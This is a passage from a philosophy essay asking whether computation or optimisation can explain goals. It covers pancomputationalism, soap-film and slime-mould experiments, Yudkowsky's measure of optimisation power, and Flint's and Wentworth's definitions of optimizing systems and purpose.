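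A more serious problem for an account of goals is that his definition deliberately includes very simple automata. He accepts that everything runs some automaton, even if it has only one state, and that most things run one with two. Suppose an automaton has the states "home" and "away". A disturbance moves it from home to away, and otherwise it returns from away to home. The ball in the valley runs this automaton reliably, and would have done so whenever we pushed it. A thermostat described just as coarsely runs the same one. So the algorithmic reply is true in its strong form, but it doesn't give us a reason to treat the thermostat differently from the ball. To distinguish them, we have to look at the thermostat's more detailed program, in which one part registers temperature and another responds to it.

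The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls this view limited pancomputationalism, as opposed to the unlimited kind, on which everything performs every computation. Campbell and Yang, in *Does the Solar System Compute the Laws of Motion?*, note that the limited kind follows from any account that requires only the right behaviour in actual and possible circumstances, since every deterministic system then computes some function. People usually take that to trivialise computation. But everything has a temperature too, and it is still useful to know what a thing's temperature is. Similarly, although we learn nothing from the fact that a process runs some algorithm, we may learn a good deal from finding out which one it runs.

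### Unused possibilities and reversible labels

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, tries to defend a weaker version of Putnam's result. He argues that over a limited period every open system goes through the same sequence of states as a given automaton running a given program. If minds depend on computation, this may be enough for the critic, since it is strange that what a person feels now should depend on what an idle part of their brain would have done in circumstances that never arose. Chalmers takes this worry seriously and credits the philosopher Tim Maudlin with an elaborate version of it.

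This argument is much weaker when applied to goals. Two torpedoes might follow exactly the same path to a ship that never moves, though only one of them would have turned if the ship had moved. Only that torpedo has the ship as its target rather than merely hitting it, even though the two never behave differently. What a thing would have done is irrelevant to its goal only if its goal is just where it ended up, and very few people think that.

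An example that *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) takes from Spencer and colleagues supports Searle better. Suppose an electronic gate outputs 5 volts when both its inputs are at 5 volts, and 0 volts otherwise. If 5 volts means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR. No test of the gate, however many possible circumstances it covers, will show which interpretation is correct. Chalmers could say that the gate objectively computes both, and that an observer only chooses which to mention.

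Changing the labels doesn't change a thermostat's goal. Whether we call the closed contact 1 or 0, the furnace burns when the room is cold, and the room gets warmer. But an algorithm alone doesn't specify a goal. A thermostat miswired so that "burn" and "stop" are swapped could run the same abstract program as an ordinary one. Its goal depends on how its inputs and outputs physically connect to the room, so a computational account of goals has to include those connections as part of the process.

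Researchers who study artificial neural networks face the same difficulty. To find the algorithm a network runs, they change values inside it and check whether its output changes as a proposed algorithm predicts. This is a practical way of asking what each part would do if another were different. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) describes a result by Sutter and colleagues as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's. If there is no limit on how complicated the pairing between the network's values and the algorithm's variables can be, then under fairly mild assumptions any network counts as running any algorithm. Sutter's group found perfect matches even in networks with random weights, which could not do the task. The pairing itself can therefore do the computing, as the table did for the rock, so something has to limit it.

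In 2024, Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini proposed requiring every physical state that we pair with a computational state to carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a rock warming in the sun, whose successive temperatures someone might pair with 0, 1, 0, 1. The rock fails the requirement because anyone who knows its temperature can tell whether this is the first 1 or the second, which they couldn't tell from "1" alone. Putnam's rock fails for the same reason, since we can tell from s4 that this is the second red. A voltage in a working computer chip passes, because knowing that it is slightly higher or lower gives us no more information about what the program will do.

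### Wolfram on purpose as a shorthand

In *Pancomputationalism*, Vincent Müller (2014) distinguishes two readings of the claim that everything computes, one that the world *is* a computer and the other that we can *describe* it as one. These are roughly the strong and weak forms of the algorithmic reply, applied to the whole world. He rejects both as theories, because the strong one would make physical facts depend on computational ones, and the facts about the world don't settle which computer the weak one should describe it as. He allows that the claim may be a useful metaphor.

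Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software designer, holds the strong view. He argues that the universe follows a simple program, and he thinks that nearly all processes that are not obviously simple perform equally sophisticated computations. On that view, a turbulent river's computations are as sophisticated as a brain's. Wolfram is therefore the person best placed to use the algorithmic reply to give goals to everything, if anyone can.

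In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram says that we describe a system in terms of purpose when this seems simpler than describing its mechanism. We tend to call a simple constraint the system's purpose if the system always moves towards satisfying it, as people do with physical systems that minimise energy and with natural selection for fitness. In a note on teleology, he adds that any equation that states a constraint can be read as describing a purpose of some kind. He prefers to study explicit rules, which determine what happens next without referring to an eventual outcome. So he accepts that everything runs an algorithm, and regards purpose as a convenient way of talking about some of the results.

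Wolfram suggests guessing whether somebody set a system up for a purpose by looking at how much it does that the purpose doesn't require. His example uses two cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly recolour a row of cells based on each cell's colour and those of its neighbours. In rule 254, a cell turns black if it or either of its neighbours was black, so a single black cell becomes a block of three, then five, then seven. In rule 30, a cell turns black if only its left neighbour was black, or if its left neighbour was white and at least one of the other two cells was black. The pattern widens at the same rate, but its interior is a complicated mix of black and white. Somebody who wanted a pattern that expands evenly would more plausibly choose rule 254, because rule 30 does so much else.

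This is a reasonable test for a designer's intentions, but a poor one for goals. As Wolfram points out, engineers' products are rarely close to minimal. Organisms aren't either. The bacterium does many things besides swim towards sugar, while the ball rolling downhill does almost nothing extra.

### Computers as things with a use

On the accounts so far, whether a process computes depends on its structure. Some philosophers and physicists think the process must also have a role. *Order-theoretic models for decision-making* (2024) objects that pancomputationalists leave out preparation and measurement. To compute with a physical system, we have to set it up to represent the problem and then read the answer from it.

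In *When does a physical system compute?* (2013), Horsman, Stepney and colleagues define physical computing as using a physical system to find out how an abstract process would turn out. *Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015) gives the example of adding the binary numbers 01 and 10. Someone encodes the numbers in the state of a device, lets the device run, and decodes its final state as 11. To trust the answer, they need a good theory of the device, and the device's answers should match, within some tolerance, the ones they have already worked out on paper. They can then use it for sums they haven't worked out.

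This rules out Putnam's rock, because nobody could use it to find out what the traffic light will do next. To know that s4 means red, a person must already have worked out the light's sequence on paper. The philosopher Jack Copeland made a similar objection, that whoever draws up such a table has already done all the computation.

Horsman and colleagues think that "everything computes" is either false or trivial, and useless either way. But their definition requires a user, which seems to exclude nature altogether, and that was the original complaint against computational accounts of goals. They reply that the computational entity, their term for whatever does the representing, need not be human or conscious, or have intentions. In 2017 three of them, with the biologist Peter Young, argued that even bacteria qualify, because they represent information in *arbitrary* signal molecules. That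 seems to me the most helpful idea in this literature for distinguishing the bacterium from the ball. Inside the cell, a protein that doesn't chemically resemble sugar signals that sugar is increasing, and a different protein could have done the same job if the motors had responded to it. The slope pushes the ball directly, without any such signal.

Still, it is hard to say what "use" means for a bacterium without saying that it uses the protein *in order to* find food. Shagrir's related view in *The Nature of Physical Computation* is that laptops and nervous systems compute partly because their states have meaning, while stomachs, hurricanes and rocks do not compute. On this view, anyone explaining goals through computation would have to explain meaning without mentioning goals.

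Piccinini wanted to avoid this dependence on meaning. In *Does Computation Require Representation?* (2015), he complains that even sophisticated ways of pairing physical with computational states lead to pancomputationalism. He starts instead with mechanisms, which are organised parts that do things, and adds an account of what the mechanisms of organisms and artifacts are for. On his account, a physical computer is a mechanism with computing as one of its functions. He defines computing as processing something according to a rule that is sensitive only to differences between that thing's parts. Weather systems have no functions, so they don't compute, even if a computer can predict them well. The account also explains how a computer can make mistakes. If a faulty calculator answers 5 when someone adds 2 and 2, a purely causal account implies that it has correctly computed some other function,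 whereas Piccinini's account implies that it has failed to compute the function it is supposed to compute.

### Goals, computation and function in a circle

Suppose somebody combines this with a computational account of goals. They say that sugar is the bacterium's goal because the bacterium runs a certain algorithm. They agree with Piccinini that it counts as running that algorithm because some of its parts have the function of doing so. They may then say that those parts have a function because they contribute to the organism's goals, which is the theory of function that Piccinini and Corey Maley defended in 2017. The explanation is then circular, because the bacterium's goal depends on its computing, its computing depends on its parts' functions, and those functions depend on its goal.

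The account isn't quite circular, because it involves two kinds of goal. The bacterium swims towards sugar, but the goals that confer functions are general ones such as survival and reproduction, which Piccinini and Maley settle on other grounds. One can consistently explain the goal of reaching sugar by these general goals. But then no algorithm gives the bacterium the goal of survival, and the computational account explains only lesser goals.

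An etiological theory of function avoids the circle, since a history of selection doesn't presuppose goals. But, as with swampman, a bacterium that came together by chance this morning would have no functions, so it wouldn't compute or have a goal, even though it would swim like any other. For artifacts, the function comes from designers and users, which brings back the objection that their goals are borrowed. Another option is to drop functions and rely on structure, as Chalmers does, and accept that the ball runs a simple algorithm of its own. I think this is the best choice for someone who cares about goals, because a goal, unlike a function, doesn't have to involve a standard of working properly. However, computation alone then no longer separates things with goals from things without them.

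Coelho Mollo, in *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, defends Piccinini's approach but finds a different tension in it. A computation is independent of its medium, so the same one can run on voltages, water pressure or beer tins if the parts can vary in the right ways. Functions, however, seem to depend heavily on the medium. Hearts have their function because they moved blood, and something with only the abstract structure of a heart would not have kept anybody alive. It is therefore unclear how anything could have a function that doesn't depend on what it is made of.

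He thinks it is too generous to say that a part computes whenever its function is to turn one physical quantity into another by a rule, because thermometers, cell membranes and simple thermostats would then all be computers. But tying each function to a particular quantity, such as voltage, would mean that an electronic and a hydraulic machine could never perform the same computation. He proposes that in some cases a part has its function because of its abstract structure. Computer designers start from a blueprint that doesn't mention materials, then choose materials that fit it. For minds, he relies on functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of the pattern of causes among its parts, not their material. Digestion is different, because a stomach has to break up actual food. He acknowledges that his answer for brains depends on functionalism being right.

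The solution may well save the notion of a computer, but it does very little for a computational account of goals. Under it, the simple thermostat, the model for such accounts since the 1940s, does not compute. The bacterium is a borderline case. It could use another protein as its internal signal, but its receptors have to bind real molecules and its motors have to move it through real water. If we want to say that the bacterium and the thermostat have goals, we need a less strict standard than Coelho Mollo's.

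Recent exchanges have mostly been about consciousness, but they disagree on the same point. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) treats triviality as a problem for views that identify computation with a formal pairing and ignore mechanism. It grants that we have to choose which variables to describe and where to draw a system's boundaries, but points out that every science does the same. *From Maps to Metabolism* accepts that computation depends on an observer and looks instead to the way organisms produce and maintain themselves, as Kant and Jonas did. The reply about variables seems right as far as it goes, since a biologist who chooses to describe the bacterium's receptors and not its colour has no say in what the receptors do.

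### Soap films

Experiments in which natural processes seem to solve hard problems provide test cases for computational accounts of purpose. One such problem is to connect a set of points with lines of the smallest possible total length, adding junctions wherever they help. Computer scientists call the solution a Steiner tree and know of no method that finds it quickly for every large set of points. According to an old story, if pegs are placed between two glass plates and dipped in soapy water, the soap film forms the shortest network that joins the pegs. *P=NP*, which Selmer Bringsjord and Joshua Taylor posted in 2004, used this claim to argue that a class of apparently hard problems must be easy.

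In *NP-complete Problems and Physical Reality*, Aaronson reports testing this himself. He bought two 8-by-9-inch glass plates, cut copper rods into one-inch pegs, fixed them with suction cups, and dipped the assembly in a tub of liquid soap. He used standard test problems with three to seven points. With three or four pegs, the film usually formed the shortest network, but it did worse with more. Dipping the same pegs again could give an entirely different network. Sometimes the film left out a peg or formed a triangular bubble, which no shortest network could contain. Some films started in a poor arrangement and slowly improved, which could take around ten seconds even with only four or five pegs. He gives no success rates, and his hands may have disturbed the film, but one would need far better results than these to believe the claim.

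The film can get stuck in a network that isn't the shortest. With four pegs at the corners of a rectangle 3 inches wide and 2 inches high, the shortest network has a horizontal line along the middle that forks at each end, with a total length of 3 + 2√3, or about 6.46 inches. A network with a vertical line that forks at the top and bottom has a length of 2 + 3√3, or about 7.20 inches, but every small change makes it longer, so a film that starts there will stay. Aaronson compares this to a rock that stays in a mountain crevice even though it could get lower by first rolling up.

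On the account of Horsman and colleagues, Aaronson did use the film as a computer, because he encoded a problem in the pegs and read off an answer. For more than a few pegs, it was a bad computer. A film that forms between pegs on a beach isn't a computer. I don't think forming the shortest network is the film's goal in either place. If it were, we should expect a film in the vertical arrangement to move to the horizontal one. We can predict what the film will do by assuming that it shrinks wherever it can, and surface tension completely explains that behavior. When the film does form the shortest network, the result just happens to solve a problem.

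Folding proteins also settle into low-energy states, and Horsman and colleagues mention them among the things people have described as computing. Proteins reach these states much more reliably than soap films find the shortest networks. Aaronson suggests that proteins probably evolved not to get stuck, since one that folded unpredictably could harm the organism relying on it. An artificial protein designed to encode a hard problem would have no such history, so there would be no particular reason to expect it to fold quickly.

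### Slime mould in a maze and around Tokyo

*Physarum polycephalum*, a yellow slime mould, is a single giant cell that spreads out in search of food and moves fluid through a network of tubes. In *Maze-solving by an amoeboid organism* (2000), Toshiyuki Nakagaki, Hiroyasu Yamada and Ágota Tóth described what it did in a small maze. They cut the walls out of plastic film, which the mould avoids because it is dry, and laid them on damp agar. They put pieces of mould throughout the maze, and these merged into one organism that filled every passage. Then they placed blocks of agar containing ground oats at two points.

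The route between the blocks offered a choice of two paths in two places. In one place the paths were about 41 and 33 millimetres long, and in the other about 44 and 45. Within about four hours the mould had withdrawn from the dead ends. After another four hours a thick tube joined the two blocks of food. The tube always followed the 33-millimetre path, and it followed the two nearly equal paths about equally often. The researchers called this cellular computation and suggested that it showed a primitive kind of intelligence.

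The mould filled the whole maze at the start and solved it by pruning, rather than by finding its way through as a rat would. Nakagaki's group later explained the pruning with models in which tubes that carry a lot of fluid widen and tubes that carry little shrink. In the simplest version, if D measures how easily fluid passes through a tube and Q is the flow, D changes at the rate |Q| − D. The flow through a tube is proportional to D divided by its length. If the tubes start out equal, the 33-millimetre one carries about 55 per cent of the fluid and the 41-millimetre one 45 per cent. The shorter tube therefore widens relative to the longer one, which increases its share further until it carries all the fluid. With lengths of 44 and 45 millimetres, the shares start at 50.6 and 49.4 per cent, so a slight irregularity in a tube can determine which one survives.

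The mould's network of tubes is a much better case of a natural process running an algorithm than the soap film. The tubes are separate parts, each changes according to what flows through it, and we can say what would happen if somebody pinched one. So the network passes Chalmers's test for implementing a procedure that people can also run on a laptop. I think it fails Coelho Mollo's test, because the tubes are there to carry nutrients, which makes them more like a gut than a circuit. The shortest path also isn't necessarily the mould's goal, since no part of the mould registers the length of a path. If it has a goal, that is more likely to be a good connection to its food, and the path gets shorter because short tubes carry more.

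A decade later Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and others gave the mould a larger problem, which they described in *Rules for Biologically Inspired Adaptive Network Design* (2010). They placed 36 pieces of food on a flat surface in the positions of towns around Tokyo, and a piece of mould in the position of the city. In some trials they shone light on the areas that corresponded to mountains and water, because the mould avoids bright light. In about a day the mould had spread over the whole map and then thinned out into a network of tubes connecting the pieces of food.

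They compared these networks with the region's actual railways. The mould's networks were on average about 1.75 times as long as the shortest set of direct links that would connect all the towns, though this varied a good deal between trials. The railways were about 1.8 times as long. Journeys between towns were about equally direct in both. The railways were less vulnerable to damage. A single break would cut off part of the rail network in about 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 14 per cent for mould grown with the light and 20 per cent for mould grown without it.

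The mould's impressive scores show that it reached a compromise between total length and convenience similar to the railway's, not that it worked out where to put a railway. There was no correct answer for it to find. A network can also score well without following the same lines on the map, and the experimenters' placement of the food determined much of the result. The better evidence of an algorithm is again the rule about widening and shrinking tubes. The researchers ran it on a computer and, by adjusting how strongly the tubes responded to flow, produced networks that were shorter or more robust. Unlike the mould, they were using the rule to design networks.

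## Optimisation as a test of goals, from 2008

If even a ball rolling into a valley runs some algorithm, running an algorithm can't be what gives a thing a goal. A narrower test would be whether the thing optimises, meaning that it finds the best option by some standard, or at least a good one. The slime mould impressed people because its tube followed the shorter path, and a process that reliably reaches the better of several outcomes looks more purposeful than one that just goes through steps. From 2008 onwards, several writers on artificial intelligence tried to find a definition of optimisation that covered people, programs and natural selection, and they soon had to decide whether it should also cover water running downhill.

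### Measuring optimisation in bits

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed ranking all possible outcomes of a process from worst to best and working out what fraction are at least as good as the one that occurred. The process's optimisation power, in bits, is the base-two logarithm of one over that fraction, so halving the fraction adds one bit. *How to measure optimisation power* gives the example of a result that only one random try in a million would equal, which is worth log₂ 1,000,000, or 19.9 bits.

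Ten books can stand on a shelf in 3,628,800 different orders, only one of which is perfectly alphabetical. Someone who produces that order has exerted log₂ 3,628,800, or about 21.8, bits of optimisation. We can rank the orders by how many pairs of books are out of sequence. If the person leaves one pair of neighbours the wrong way round, ten orders are at least as good as theirs (the perfect one and the nine with a single swapped pair of neighbours). That is one order in every 362,880, or about 18.5 bits.

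We could calculate this only because we knew that the person wanted alphabetical order. If a child shuffles the books with her eyes shut, the result is also one order out of 3,628,800, and she scores the full 21.8 bits if we assume she wanted exactly that order. We therefore can't use the measure to find out what a process is aiming at. Yudkowsky raised this problem himself. If thirty coin flips give an unremarkable string of heads and tails, he asked, how do you know that no mind wanted that exact string?

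Yudkowsky's answer is to imagine sending somebody a description of everything you observe. Mentioning a mind and its wishes is worthwhile only if it makes the whole message shorter. Saying that something wanted a particular string of thirty coin flips doesn't shorten the message, because you still have to list every flip to say what it wanted. But if a librarian keeps putting the books back after visitors disturb them, "she wants them in alphabetical order" replaces a list of every arrangement you will find from now on. Yudkowsky offers this as a rule for when to take the intentional stance.

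Yudkowsky adds that no description without optimisation should work better. Saying that a trick coin wants to land heads predicts no more than saying that it always lands heads. Describing a system as an optimiser is useful when we can interfere with it and no longer predict its next steps, yet still predict a narrow final outcome. The ball fails this test because we can predict its whole path after a push. A turbulent river comes closer, since we can predict that it will reach the sea without being able to predict its eddies. It fails only because we can already predict that outcome from the fact that water runs downhill. He admits that the condition depends on what the observer knows, so a powerful enough mind might not need the intentional stance even for people.

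The measure also needs a baseline, and *How to measure optimisation power* questions what counts as a "random try". If we pick positions at random, a ball that stops within the lowest metre of a valley a kilometre wide scores about 10 bits. A thermostat that keeps a room between 20 and 21 degrees, when the temperature could have been anywhere from 0 to 32, scores 5. The ball outscores the thermostat, which is the same problem as with the ball in the crater. The summary of Yudkowsky's idea in *[SEQ RERUN] Measuring Optimization Power* uses a different baseline, which is how likely the outcome would be without the process. For the thermostat, that is how often the room would be at 20 degrees with the wire cut. The ball has no wire to cut, and if we leave gravity and friction in place, it would reach the bottom anyway, so its score is log₂ 1, or zero.

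*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this choice explicit. It requires both preferences and a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if nobody acted, or if somebody took some standard action. This helps with goals, because anyone who credits the ball with 10 bits must now say what they imagine being absent. Nagel's independence condition was a similar requirement.

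A high score is not always evidence of an optimiser, either. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* pointed out that if every optimiser worth considering would score at least 100 bits, then a score of 10 bits is evidence against an optimiser, even though chance alone would do that well only once in 1,024 tries.

### Does water running downhill optimise?

Determinism can't distinguish water from a mind. Another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay noted that a program now plays provably perfect draughts. If water doesn't optimise because its course is fixed, the same reasoning implies that the program doesn't either, and that playing draughts takes no optimisation.

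On LessWrong, a discussion site that grew out of Yudkowsky's essays, one contributor argued that water flowing downhill optimises in the strict mathematical sense. The contributor said that the water's objective function, the quantity it maximises, is entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. The basic laws of physics allow water to flow uphill, but it flows down because there are vastly more ways for its energy to end up spread out as heat.

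An opponent replied that gravity explains the water's behaviour, and that a quantity can rise without anything optimising it. A country's output may grow every year without anyone concluding that the country is maximising it. On this view, people who say that water optimises are watching what happens and then calling the result the objective.

A third contributor agreed with that description but didn't think it was a decisive criticism, because biologists do much the same with natural selection. They work out fitness by counting surviving offspring, and then say that selection increases fitness. That claim is informative because they can use the fitness of past generations to predict how the present one will do. So if selection counts as an optimiser, the water can't be ruled out just because its objective is inferred from its behaviour.

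This contributor proposed that water lacks *retargetability*. If the environment changes, natural selection will take a population in a completely different direction by the same mechanism, and a rational agent taught new tastes will choose different actions by the same reasoning. It is harder to imagine giving water a new "downhill". If somebody put magnets under a table so that iron balls rolling across it came to rest wherever the magnets pulled them, the contributor might agree to call that optimisation.

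The person defending water as an optimiser replied that you can carve a surface into any shape and pour water over it, and the water will find a low point of whatever function of two variables you carved. They also complained that nobody else defines optimisation by retargetability. That complaint matters little, but the carved surface is a good reply. Digging a new channel changes where water goes, much as adding an antibiotic to a dish of bacteria changes what survives there. In both cases the surroundings change and the process stays the same. In another thread, someone denied that evolution has adjustable values at all, because nobody can set it to make paperclips and it only ever favours whichever genes spread. One could make the same objection about water, since it only ever flows down.

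Retargetability works better as a test if we require the surroundings to stay the same. A householder can turn the dial of a thermostat without changing anything else in the room, and an advertisement can make someone want a different brand of milk without changing what is in the shops. Neither the water nor natural selection can be redirected in this way, so the proposal separates people and thermostats from evolution as well as from the water. Anyone who thinks that organisms have goals and evolution doesn't will count that in the proposal's favour.

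Some contributors said that everything optimises to some degree. One suggested that gravity optimises for bringing masses close together, but does so badly, since so many masses stay apart. The obvious reply was that gravity optimises very well if the target is for objects to follow the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. We will find powerful optimisers everywhere if we can choose the target after seeing the result.

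### Flint's optimizing systems

Alex Flint, who writes about AI safety, tried to avoid these arguments by not looking for a separate optimiser. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), he defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from any of a large set of configurations, its basin of attraction, into a smaller set, its target, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint acknowledges that people who study how systems change over time call such a target an attractor. A reviewer of the essay thought the condition about disturbances redundant, since a system that is still inside its basin after a disturbance will still head for the target.

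Flint's first example is a short program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. The slope of that function at x is 4x(x² − 2). The program starts with x at 1, where the slope is −4, subtracts a thousandth of the slope to get 1.004, and repeats this step until the slope is almost zero. By then x is 1.41421356.

If somebody overwrites x while the program is running, the program recovers. For example, if x becomes 5, the slope there is 460, so the next value is 4.54, then about 4.20, and the estimate keeps falling until it reaches the square root of two. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you changed a variable they were using, as a web server probably would.

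Flint says that the program will recover from any number the computer can store, but with the steps he chose, it won't recover from all of them.

| New value of x | What the program does |
|---|---|
| 5 | Returns to √2 |
| −1 | Settles on −√2, which minimises the function equally well |
| 0 | Stops at once, because the slope there is zero |
| 30 | Jumps to −78, then to about 1,800, and never recovers |

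The variable x returns to the positive root from every value between 0 and about 15.9, but from outside that range it may end at either root or at neither. This is consistent with the definition, because Flint holds that every basin has an edge. But the program fails from 30 whether or not anyone has noticed, so one can't infer the basin from the programmer's intention.

The example usefully narrows the computational account to processes that return to their course after a disturbance, which most algorithms don't do. But the definition may leave out too much. Some of Flint's commenters thought that a program that solved x² = 2 by algebra, in one step, was plainly optimising too, although it has no intermediate estimate from which to recover. The snake's strike in the 1943 essay is similar, because nothing corrects it once it has begun.

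### The ball, the satellite, the billiard table and the tree

Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system. It reaches the bottom from anywhere in the valley, even if someone changes its position or speed on the way, though not if someone turns it into a cube. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the ball can also get past a barrier across the slope, because the robot will lift it over. Flint thinks there is a continuum from the ball alone to the ball with a clever robot, with no point at which optimisation begins.

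A satellite is not an optimizing system. After a push it follows a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. (Later in the essay Flint gives a satellite as an example of a system that settles into a stable loop, which seems to be a slip.)

Flint also excludes a table of moving billiard balls, because shifting one ball while the others are moving changes the arrangement in which they come to rest. But this depends on the choice of target. Friction eventually stops the balls whatever you do to them, and the states in which every ball is still are a tiny fraction of the possible combinations of position and motion. Flint lets a target set have many members, so if "at rest somewhere" is an acceptable target, the billiard table is an optimizing system. One of his commenters raised the same difficulty with a metal bar, which tends towards an even temperature from almost any pattern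 of hot and cold.

Another commenter objected that anyone can enlarge a basin by adding irrelevant variables that always return to zero. For example, a panel of a hundred switches, each with a spring that turns it off when released, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings and returns to one of them from all the rest. The panel meets the definition and scores 100 bits by Yudkowsky's measure, while the person who sorted the books scored fewer than 22. Clearly, we don't admire the person who sorted the books for the size of the basin relative to the target.

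The definition does exclude a bottle cap. Daniel Filan had pointed out that a cap keeps water inside a bottle, a small region compared with everywhere the water could go, so some definitions would count the cap as an optimiser. Flint answers that the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin. The cap also does not bring back any molecule that gets out.

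Flint's best natural example is a tree, which he imagines sealed in a box with soil and air, a hundred metres on each side. Nearly all arrangements of the atoms in the box are a uniform gas, and very few contain a full-grown tree. Yet the system reaches one of those few whether it starts with a seed, a sapling, or a tree that has lost a branch. Even if someone fells the tree, he says, it will sprout a new trunk. A disturbed tree may end up a different shape, but it still becomes full-grown.

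Flint concludes that no single part of the tree in the box does the optimising. Natural selection explains how seeds like this one came to exist, but it doesn't make this one grow. The DNA is a better candidate, but it does nothing without the cell's machinery, and the cells depend on the leaves and roots for energy and water. This fits well with Kant, who also chose a tree and said that its parts produce one another. Flint's description adds a test, because you can cut the tree and see whether it regrows. But it leaves out the mutual production that Kant thought essential, since a ball in a valley passes the same kind of test without producing any of its parts.

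A sealed box eventually runs out of usable energy, and then the tree dies and decays, so no closed system stays at this kind of target forever. Flint suggests either assuming an outside source of power or considering only where the system tends to go before a certain time. That seems fair, since a thermostat counts as a regulator even though it will eventually rust.

### What can change a system's target

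Two of the three measures Flint uses to grade optimising systems are robustness and duality. Robustness is how many kinds of disturbance a system can absorb, and how large they can be. Duality is how clearly the system divides into a part that optimises and a part that is optimised. A robot moving a vase has high duality. You can push the vase around as much as you like and the robot will still deliver it, but a small fault in the robot's circuits may stop it for good. The tree has little duality, and its robustness is spread across its parts.

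A system is retargetable if a microscopic change could give it a different target while leaving it an optimizing system. Altering a few memory cells can make the robot put the vase somewhere else, and flipping a sign in the other robot's code could make it carry the ball to the highest point of the valley rather than the lowest. A ball and a valley alone generally can't be retargeted this way. Flint places the tree in between because making it grow leaves of a different shape would require altering the DNA in all its cells at once.

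Flint answers the argument about carved surfaces by requiring the change to be tiny. Digging a valley takes effort in proportion to the result, whereas turning a dial takes almost none. The miswired thermostat counts as retargeted because swapping two wires was enough to make it pursue a hot room. The bacterium also does well on this test, because a small change to a receptor gene can alter which chemicals its descendants move towards. When such a small change has such a large effect, the system probably contains some part that, like the dial, represents the target and does little else. Retargetability is therefore good evidence for the inner structure that earlier tests were meant to detect.

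A system can have a goal without being retargetable. An engineer could build a robot with five copies of its instructions that constantly correct one another, so that no small change would alter its goal. That robot would be less retargetable than the original, but nobody would say it had less of a goal. Similarly, people who can't be talked out of an ambition still have it.

A faulty sensor raises another difficulty. One of Flint's commenters noticed that you can make a thermostat hold a different temperature either by turning the dial or by tampering with the sensor. If the sensor reads five degrees too high, a thermostat set to 20 will keep the room at 15. On Flint's definition, its target is now 15 degrees. But we could just as naturally say that its target is still 20 and its reading of the room is wrong. His definition can't express this second description because it identifies the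 target only by where the whole system goes, so a wrong reading can never make the system miss its target.

Flint says that people discover optimizing systems rather than design them. The possible arrangements of the world include countless basins, some large and some small, and all we can do is move the world into one and let it settle. On this view, a thermostat is an arrangement of metal that was always going to settle near 20 degrees if anyone put it together. This answers the objection that the account omits nature, because valleys and trees qualify on the same terms as machines. It also gives some support to Kennaway's reply about borrowed purposes, because where a system goes depends on its arrangement, regardless of who arranged it.

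But in this sense, people discovered every artefact. A suspension bridge is also one possible arrangement of steel. So we can't learn anything from the claim about what a bridge or a thermostat is for.

The definition requires little. Flint says that a system that passes the rim of its basin "dies", and by that standard a ball kicked over the ridge into the next valley has died. A commenter asked whether adding a large black hole to the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimises for having a large black hole in the middle. Flint replied that it does, and compared it with a ball rolling down a hill. Most of the stars would go on orbiting as the satellite does, and only matter that lost energy would fall in. Enough matter might still fall in to satisfy the definition, and Flint is consistent in accepting the result. But being an optimizing system then falls far short of having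 a goal in any sense that would interest a biologist.

The reviewer of Flint's essay thought it left out learning. An agent can steer many different worlds towards an outcome without knowing in advance which one it is in. Without that requirement, the reviewer said, we would have to describe global warming as optimising for higher temperatures. In *Defining optimization*, the research group Dovetail accepts that every attractor is an optimiser, but calls such cases boring and says that the interesting optimisers are the ones we call agents. It also reports that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted. Both responses still count the ball as an optimiser and do not explain what makes something an agent.

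### Purpose as the shortest description

Yudkowsky's remark about shorter messages suggests a different approach, in which purpose depends on how best to describe a thing. John Wentworth developed a version of this approach in 2024, in the dialogue by Ramana and colleagues. He starts with a jigsaw puzzle, guesses that many kinds of alien mind would think the pieces were *supposed* to fit together, and asks what pattern in the pieces they would be noticing.

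Steve suspects that we are just using our knowledge that somebody made the puzzle. He imagines spending decades collecting pieces of driftwood that happen to fit together into a sphere with almost no gaps, and asks whether those pieces are supposed to fit together. Wentworth says that they aren't while they lie scattered among all the other driftwood in the world, but that they are once collected in a pile. Steve then imagines the same pile washing ashore by pure chance. Wentworth accepts that this pile has the purpose too. Anyone who wants purpose to depend on what a thing is like now must agree, and must also accept that swampman's heart has a purpose.

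He explains that the shortest description of some things is a program that contains a maximisation step. Such a program selects, from all the arrangements that meet certain constraints, the one that scores highest on an objective. If this program is much shorter than any program without a maximisation step, it is reasonable to describe the thing as optimised for that objective.

Suppose you know the shapes of a million pieces of driftwood along a coast and want to tell someone which hundred are in a pile. Listing them takes about 1,470 bits, even if the order doesn't matter. The description "the hundred pieces that pack best into a ball" picks out the same pieces in perhaps a couple of hundred bits. If the pieces are spread out along the beach, you also have to describe where each one lies, so the maximisation step saves a smaller and smaller share of the total. Wentworth therefore answers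 Steve's question about how close together the pieces must be by saying that purpose fades gradually as they spread out.

Steve objects that a short description is not enough, since a rock has one too but has no purpose. The shortest description of everything may be the laws of physics and the initial conditions of the universe, and that description would contain no purposes. The principle of least action, from which physicists can derive much of physics, raises the opposite problem. It says roughly that a system follows the path on which a certain quantity is smallest. Finding the smallest value is as much an optimisation as finding the largest, so on that reading everything would have a purpose.

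Wentworth replies that we should ask how much a further maximisation step saves someone who already knows these things. Knowing the laws of physics doesn't tell us the initial conditions, so a great deal remains uncertain. The objective also only needs to be short in terms the observer already has.

This handles the usual cases well. Someone who knows about gravity and friction, but not where a ball started, expects to find it at the bottom of the valley. Adding "it ends up as low as it can" gives them no new information. Someone who knows the same physics can't predict where a bacterium will be in ten minutes, but "near the sugar" narrows it down a good deal. The proposal also explains why people stopped thinking that falling bodies had goals, a change Nagel recalled. Until they had better physics, a goal was the shortest description available.

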